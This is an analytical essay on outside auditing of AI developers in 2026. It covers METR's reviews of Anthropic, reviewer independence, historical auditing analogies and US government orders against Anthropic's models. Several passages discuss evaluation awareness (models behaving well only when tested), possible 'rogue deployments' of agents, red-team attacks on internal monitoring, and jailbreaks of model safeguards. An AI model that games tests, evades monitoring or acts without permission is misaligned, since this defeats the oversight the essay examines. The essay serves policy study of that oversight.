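These redactions matter more than the ones in 2025. When METR reviewed the pilot sabotage report, it judged the redactions reasonable and found that only a few were relevant to its assessment. In the November study, the public evidence was too imprecise to settle whether the pace had doubled, and METR relied partly on private evidence to reach its figure of about two. It also relied partly on private evidence for its view of the coming year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,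 but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing methods for faster AI research could bring forward the danger that METR was investigating. The company therefore has a stronger case for withholding evidence of acceleration when that evidence is more alarming.

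As part of the study, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company could use such a figure as evidence that it puts safety first, but for now the public has to rely on the company's own statements.

### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

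Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. The public record does not show that METR's work forced this disclosure, though the review may have contributed. Anthropic had already written privately in August that it might have exceeded a doubling. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, it published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up with its model Opus 5.5. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose such things to investors.

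Anthropic also did not concede METR's point. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, whereas Anthropic based its November statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than either, concluding from METR's study and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

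Part of the difficulty is deciding how much of the acceleration counts. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and if the different causes simply add up, AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

the earlier rate. A rule that counted only AI's contribution would put Anthropic just below the threshold, while a rule that counted the whole increase would put it on the line. Anthropic's current policy asks only whether AI is a plausible cause of the doubling, which avoids a calculation nobody can do reliably. An outside reviewer can apply that test more easily than one that requires an exact share.

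### Auditing before the science is ready

In September, before METR's study appeared, Cotra argued that it was too early to audit claims about loss of control, because the claims are vague and the methods unsettled. No company's public safety claims cover all the important questions. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. Even a forecast for the next few months is uncertain, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. Cotra believes the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. Before anyone can write them, people need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and whether those measures work.

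METR's own reviews support much of this. In its 2025 review of Opus 4, METR doubted some of Anthropic's evidence that the model had no harmful goals, but thought the model was too limited to pose a serious risk. Its confidence about Opus 4.6 was based partly on weeks of uneventful public use and on tests of what the model could not do. The reviewers never found that Anthropic could reliably detect a model with harmful aims. They agreed that the risk was low mostly because the models were not capable enough to do great damage, a reason that weakens as models improve.

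METR also agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. It may have been right each time, and nothing has happened to show otherwise. But METR has only ever found the risk to be low, so there is not yet evidence that its method would detect a high risk.

### Tests that a model may recognise

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it limits outside reviewers as much as the company's own staff, because both rely on test results. In October 2025, METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule the problem out. Evaluation awareness was also part of METR's main disagreement in March 2026, and Anthropic listed it among the limitations of its August report.

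A simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% suspicion that a model has a harmful tendency, and that a harmless model always passes the test. If h is the chance that a harmful model passes, the suspicion that remains after a pass is

0.05 × h / (0.05 × h + 0.95).

If a harmful model cannot recognise the test and passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the estimated probability that a model is harmful from 5% to about 0.5%. If it recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to 4.5%. The test result is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who doesn't know which one applies cannot tell how much a pass should lower the estimate.

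Reviewers have some ways to reduce the problem. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic test directly whether its models could distinguish an evaluation from real use, and that it keep better records of incidents and share them with reviewers. Records of ordinary use help because they do not depend on a staged test, but a rare, serious failure may not have happened yet, and an incident log contains only what somebody noticed.

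This difficulty affects some claims more than others. METR's estimate of acceleration is based on how well models perform difficult tasks and how quickly those results improve. A model could in principle underperform, but a high score still shows that it has the ability. Claims that a model lacks harmful intentions are much harder to check, because a deceptive model would also behave well.

### Checking the reasoning and publishing the evidence

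A reviewer can catch bad reasoning even when the underlying science is unsettled. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and that an argument about full automation overlooked partial automation. It also compared the private wording on a twofold speed-up with the public wording. None of this required a theory of machine intentions. Several checks of this kind in the published reviews changed what the company or the public knew.

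An outside review can show that a safety argument is weak without showing that its conclusion is false. In May, METR found one such argument poor but its conclusion probably right. A regulator acting on that review would have had good grounds to demand better evidence, but little reason to stop the model.

A reviewer can also investigate and publish its findings without certifying that anything is safe. Under this approach, which Cotra prefers to auditing, outside scientists have to trust the investigators' honesty but not their judgement. The November study partly did this by giving several estimates, explaining why they differed and listing reasons the true acceleration might be higher or lower. Lorica could weigh the study's limitations and still judge its central finding significant.

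The redactions prevented readers from going further. Following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Legislators could examine the evidence in private, so competitors would not learn how to speed up their own research. But the legislators would need expert help to interpret it. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

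## Whether reviewers can be independent of the companies they review

METR has never disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was low. But it needs Anthropic's permission to do this work, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether that affects its findings.

A reviewer may depend on a company for money or for access that the company can withdraw. The reviewer may also have friends at the company or hope to work there, and the company may control what the reviewer publishes. Any of these can distort a review without anyone lying, because most reviews depend on close judgments, such as whether a gap in the evidence is minor or significant. A reviewer whose income comes from the company may sincerely judge the gap to be minor. An unpaid reviewer who needs access again may drop a criticism that is probably true but hard to prove. People also tend to accept explanations from a friend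 or possible employer that they would question from a stranger. If the company can edit the review, it may remove facts that would give readers reason to doubt an honest verdict.

A reviewer's slight bias toward a company can add up over many decisions. Suppose a review contains ten separate decisions, each so close that an impartial reviewer would be equally likely to decide it either way. The chance that seven or more favor the company is 17%. If the reviewer instead decides each one for the company 60% of the time, the chance is 38%, though no single decision would be clearly wrong.

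### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that AI companies should embed evaluators such as METR, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be such a check.

The essay's most serious charge concerns personal ties. It quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that the accountant's managers should not have that sort of history with the client's managers either. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under such a rule.

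METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which the companies sell use of their models. Gyges values these tokens at millions of dollars and traces some of METR's funding to people connected with Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to non-profit work on AI, are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under an earlier name, Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. It also funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR but concedes there is no proof.

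The essay's other objections are about size and power. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. If METR displeases Anthropic, the company can dismiss it.

The argument about donors is the weakest of these. METR relies on donations and commits to disclosing any conflict of interest it cannot remove. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the RAND grant. An investor in Anthropic who wanted a softer review would have to apply pressure through both Coefficient and RAND. The tokens matter more. METR uses them in its research, so a company that cut METR off would damage far more than one review.

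METR's own account is the best evidence that access affects its judgement. In early 2026 it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, so readers cannot know whether another company joined and then left. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced this rule and some smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices sounds reasonable alone, but together such choices could still favour the companies.

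METR's control over its own text varies by project. Its agreements for the four-company assessment gave no company the right to approve the public report. But when METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR then signed off on the final version. METR (2026) discloses this arrangement at the top of the page, says the work was unpaid, and refers readers to its larger November study of Anthropic.

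The best evidence of METR's independence is the criticism it has published. METR (2026) rejected the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports and later doubted the company's claim to be below a warning threshold. In its four-company assessment, METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. In March 2026 METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

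METR also examines the company's redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers asked whether Anthropic's stated reason for each redaction was right, whether the redaction struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing text was relevant to any disagreement. They accepted all five redactions, but noted that one passage withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

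The same review shows how much a reader has to take on trust. METR lacked information about whether Anthropic's training rewarded models for seeking power, and had rated this as a significant issue. Anthropic then sent more results privately, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR told readers that an automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those. The downgrade was probably right, but only someone with the same private information could confirm it.

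Gyges is right that METR cannot do what a bank supervisor does. But the claim that METR is "not meaningfully independent" goes too far, because METR has repeatedly published findings unwelcome to its host. The ties described in the essay also do not establish its accusation that Amodei made the banking comparison to sabotage regulation. METR had earlier warned against treating its informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. A strict rule against social ties would exclude many of the few people who know how to test these models, since most of them have worked together.

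But we can't tell from METR's record whether a reviewer without such ties would have been harsher. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR could easily afford this, and the review would be more useful than a general statement that some staff have strong social ties.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its systems' attack on Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently.

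OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company denied firing them for warning about the dangers of AI.

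Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

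Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it would be less willing to admit reviewers if its staff could share anything with them. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did that broke its rules, so cautious employees will share less than the rules allow. Someone who is unsure whether a frank answer to METR could get them fired has a good reason to give a short one, and the reviewer then misses the problem without being told anything false.

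OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, which had found new weaknesses, and in November METR was one of four organisations to sign an agreement with the company. The fear of tighter limits has more support, because under Apollo Research's agreement its team can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. Those employees at least know that they may talk, but the list does not protect them if their answers embarrass the company, and the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator. Contracts or laws could protect them by forbidding companies to punish an employee for answering an authorised reviewer honestly.

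### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Older industries offer better evidence of how a reviewer's terms of employment affect the verdict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since the 1990s. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The experiment followed 473 plants for two years and assigned about half of them at random to the new system.

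| | Ordinary audits | Audits in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat rate |
| Who checked the auditor | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers, who repeated about a fifth of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. When the engineers took their own readings, they found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

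The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant was not their employer, so the difference came more from the terms of the job than from the auditors' character. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which could close them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

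Rechecking only a fifth of the readings can deter cheating because the risk grows with each false one. If an auditor falsifies k readings, the chance that the engineers repeat at least one of them is

1 − 0.8ᵏ,

which is 67% for five false readings and 89% for ten.

The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show clearly which change mattered most. Many of the ordinary auditors were also reporting figures they must have known to be false. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about fees and outright falsehood than about the subtler biases that critics suspect at METR, which takes no fees.

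### Nuclear operators reviewing each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, America's nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They had realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

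About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities. The team watches operators at work, compares what it sees with the best practice in the industry, and grades the plant. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public. Rees describes how a bad grade could humiliate an executive in front of the people whose opinion mattered most.

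A bad grade also costs money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up both INPO and the insurer, and it can shut a plant down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this last power mattered. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner did little until the commission closed it in March 1987, after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO sent the owner a scathing report, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

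American reactors became much more reliable in the following decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much. Neither noticed that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio until workers found the damage in 2002.

INPO is not at all independent by an accountant's standard, because the industry pays for it and many of its reviewers go back to jobs at the utilities. But no single utility pays for its own review or picks the team, which helps protect INPO's judgement from favouritism towards one plant, though not from a mistake that the whole industry shares.

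### Boeing's in-house representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do all the checks itself. From 2009, Boeing selected these employees and its managers supervised them.

Boeing was then developing the 737 MAX, with new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings set off the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did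 not tell the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Some of what went wrong was deceit, since Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA. But the survey shows a more ordinary problem, which is that the representatives had a legal duty to the public while their pay and promotion depended on the company.

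The FAA had the powers that METR lacks, including the power to keep the aircraft on the ground. They were of little use while the agency depended on Boeing's employees to tell it what was wrong. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of the employees who acted as its representatives, and made it unlawful for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with their work.

### Which remedies would work for AI

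The Gujarat trial is a strong argument against letting a developer choose and pay its own reviewer, as Illinois will allow from 2028. The plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation, with its central fund and assigned second examiner, comes closest to the trial. Even without a law, companies could now pay into a common fund, much as the utilities jointly finance INPO, and let an outside body choose the reviewers.

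Random assignment would achieve less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because there are so few reviewers. If four organisations can do the work and each developer draws one at random every year, a developer has a one in four chance of getting the same reviewer again, compared with one in 40 if there were 40 organisations. After every change, a new team must also learn the company's systems and gain access to its secrets. Assigning a second reviewer to work alongside one who already knows the company would preserve more knowledge.

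The small number of leading developers also makes it harder for reviewers to be independent. An AI evaluator who offends one of the five or six may lose access to a large share of the field, and perhaps a future employer, whereas a pollution auditor who offends one factory has hundreds of other possible clients. Pooled funding would not remove that worry. Waiting periods before reviewers can join a company they have examined would reduce it, but would also discourage some talented people from becoming reviewers.

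A company could make reviewers' access harder to withdraw by granting it for a fixed term and agreeing to announce publicly if it ended the arrangement early. METR's rule instead allowed silent exit. In the nuclear industry, a utility that left INPO would put its insurance at risk, but no insurer has comparable influence over AI companies, so a lasting right of access would probably require a law. The Boeing case suggests that the officials enforcing such a law would also need their own staff and direct access to the company's engineers.

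Copying INPO's visiting teams would be harder. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing each other how they ran a reactor. But engineers from Anthropic or OpenAI could learn valuable secrets by inspecting the other company's training methods. When the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only released models.

Of the Gujarat trial's features, rechecking is the one AI companies could adopt most easily. There are only a handful of major reviews a year, so rechecking individual claims makes more sense than rechecking whole reviews. A second team, with no ties to the first, could rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, recount the replies to a staff survey or look at the private results that led METR to downgrade an objection. The first team would not know in advance which claims the second would choose. The drawback is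 that more people would see the company's secrets.

Rechecking works only for claims that have a definite answer. The engineers in Gujarat could put a probe into the same chimney and compare their reading with the auditor's. As Cotra argued, there is no equivalent measurement for claims about loss of control. Two honest teams could examine the same model and disagree, and a recheck would not show which was right or whether either had been lenient with the company.

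## What happened when the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026

Reviewers such as METR can criticise a company but cannot make it withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that forced Anthropic to withdraw one. The order stayed in force for 18 days. The Defense Department had already acted against the company in February because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The United States had no federal statute on frontier AI, so officials used laws written for exports and government purchasing.

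### The executive order and the release of Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The final order allows up to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

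The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government early access to these models and work with it to choose which trusted partners get them first. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme.

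Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, long before that deadline. The two share one underlying model, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests and, as a safety margin, many harmless ones that looked similar.

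On the day of the release, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. Researchers at Amazon separately got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Sacks said the White House then asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

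### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

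In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

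Foreign governments learned of the order when their own institutions lost access. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said it had cut off dozens of hospitals and companies overnight. A European Commission spokesman said such emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense only if the government was relying more on knowing who the users were than on the safeguards.

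Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

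Anthropic also promised the government that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for their research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers cannot learn from that phrase what had been wrong or what standard the model now met.

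### Export controls on access to a model

Export control law mostly works through public lists of goods and technologies that need a licence. The Commerce Department can also privately inform a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that particular transactions need a licence because of who might receive the item or how they might use it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issues a public rule.

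The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, so the department does not have to publish its reasons or make a public finding. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary law on federal rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it cannot bring the usual claim that the agency acted arbitrarily.

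Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

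The law firm doubts that either ground fits. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

Remote access is a separate problem because a customer in Toronto who queries Fable 5 receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

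The order was also far broader than its second ground. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the rule concerns particular countries, and the order covered every foreign national. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The department withdrew it before the end of the month, which left a court little time to decide any of these questions.

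Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. If a jailbreak makes a model dangerous, the model is as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal as a foreign one, but an export order can only restrict who receives it. The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5 with its safeguards unchanged. They lost access to the model, and therefore to the weakness, only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

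### Security measure or punishment

The case for the government starts with what it knew that week. Anthropic had held back the first Mythos model in April as too dangerous for general release, so only the safeguards kept similar abilities from the public. Two expert teams had reported progress in getting round them within days. If Sacks's account is right, officials first asked for a voluntary fix. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had supplied the legal argument against itself by describing its product as a munition.

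Anthropic's later tests weaken this case considerably. The company reports that older and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. On that evidence, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has published no tests of its own. However, any outside laboratory with access to the older models and Amazon's report could check Anthropic's results.

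The order's timing raised suspicion about the government's motive. The Defense Department was already in court over its treatment of Anthropic, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Amazon's role is also hard to interpret. It builds competing models, but it also stood to lose from the shutdown because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers.

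The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that it had no vendetta against Anthropic. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so officials were worried about the cyber abilities of more than one company's models. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request. Most plausibly, officials had a real concern, overestimated what Amazon had found, and had little goodwill towards Anthropic when they chose how to respond. Outsiders cannot rule out a worse motive or a better reason without seeing the letter and the evidence behind it.

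### What the June order reveals about a power to stop

The government acted three days after the release, faster than any legislature, auditor or reviewer could have. Nobody can tell whether this prevented an attack. The episode shows that officials can cut off every user's access to a model within hours if the developer complies, at least when the model is on servers run by the developer or its partners.

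Anthropic says that the American government, the British institute and private organisations all helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total, so lack of testing was not the main problem. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that the old safeguards, like the new ones, were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports their opinion accurately, the Commerce Department shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. Either Lutnick did not ask them before signing, or they had less information then, or he overruled them. Examiners' expertise is of little use if the official who can stop a model does not have to consult them.

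Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify action. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

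By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the scale's first question. The scale comes from companies whose products it would be used to judge, and Anthropic drafted its version after losing access to its market for more than two weeks. Even so, answering the scale's questions in writing on 12 June would have required an official to compare Fable 5 with other models before shutting it down.

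The order had almost no outside review. It stayed in force until the department chose to lift it, after private negotiations in which Anthropic made promises that no published rule required. Under the emergency power that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, the order would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it called for such rules to apply equally to every frontier developer. With its product suspended, Anthropic had an obvious interest in demanding better procedure, but it did not argue against the government's power to block deployments.

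The June order provides little evidence about whether the state can enforce a safety policy, because the government never publicly claimed that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy or crossed a capability threshold without the right safeguards. The order left training alone but restricted internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they had helped to build. It barred them because of their nationality, not because of any danger inside the company.

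### The Defense Department's ultimatum

The earlier dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that both sides accept.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

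In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare by itself, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

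On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

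Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the department had never before applied this label to an American company. Anthropic received the formal letter, dated 3 March, on 4 March. That same day, the official who had written the case for the designation emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

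### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two different procurement laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on risks to military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures challenged | Trump's directive to agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None of these |
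| Early ruling | Suspended the measures in March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute and acted arbitrarily. The government justified its action solely with a four-page memorandum, in which it argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

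Nobody can fully rule out that fear, but it applies to every supplier. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models, so its only remaining objection was its distrust of Anthropic.

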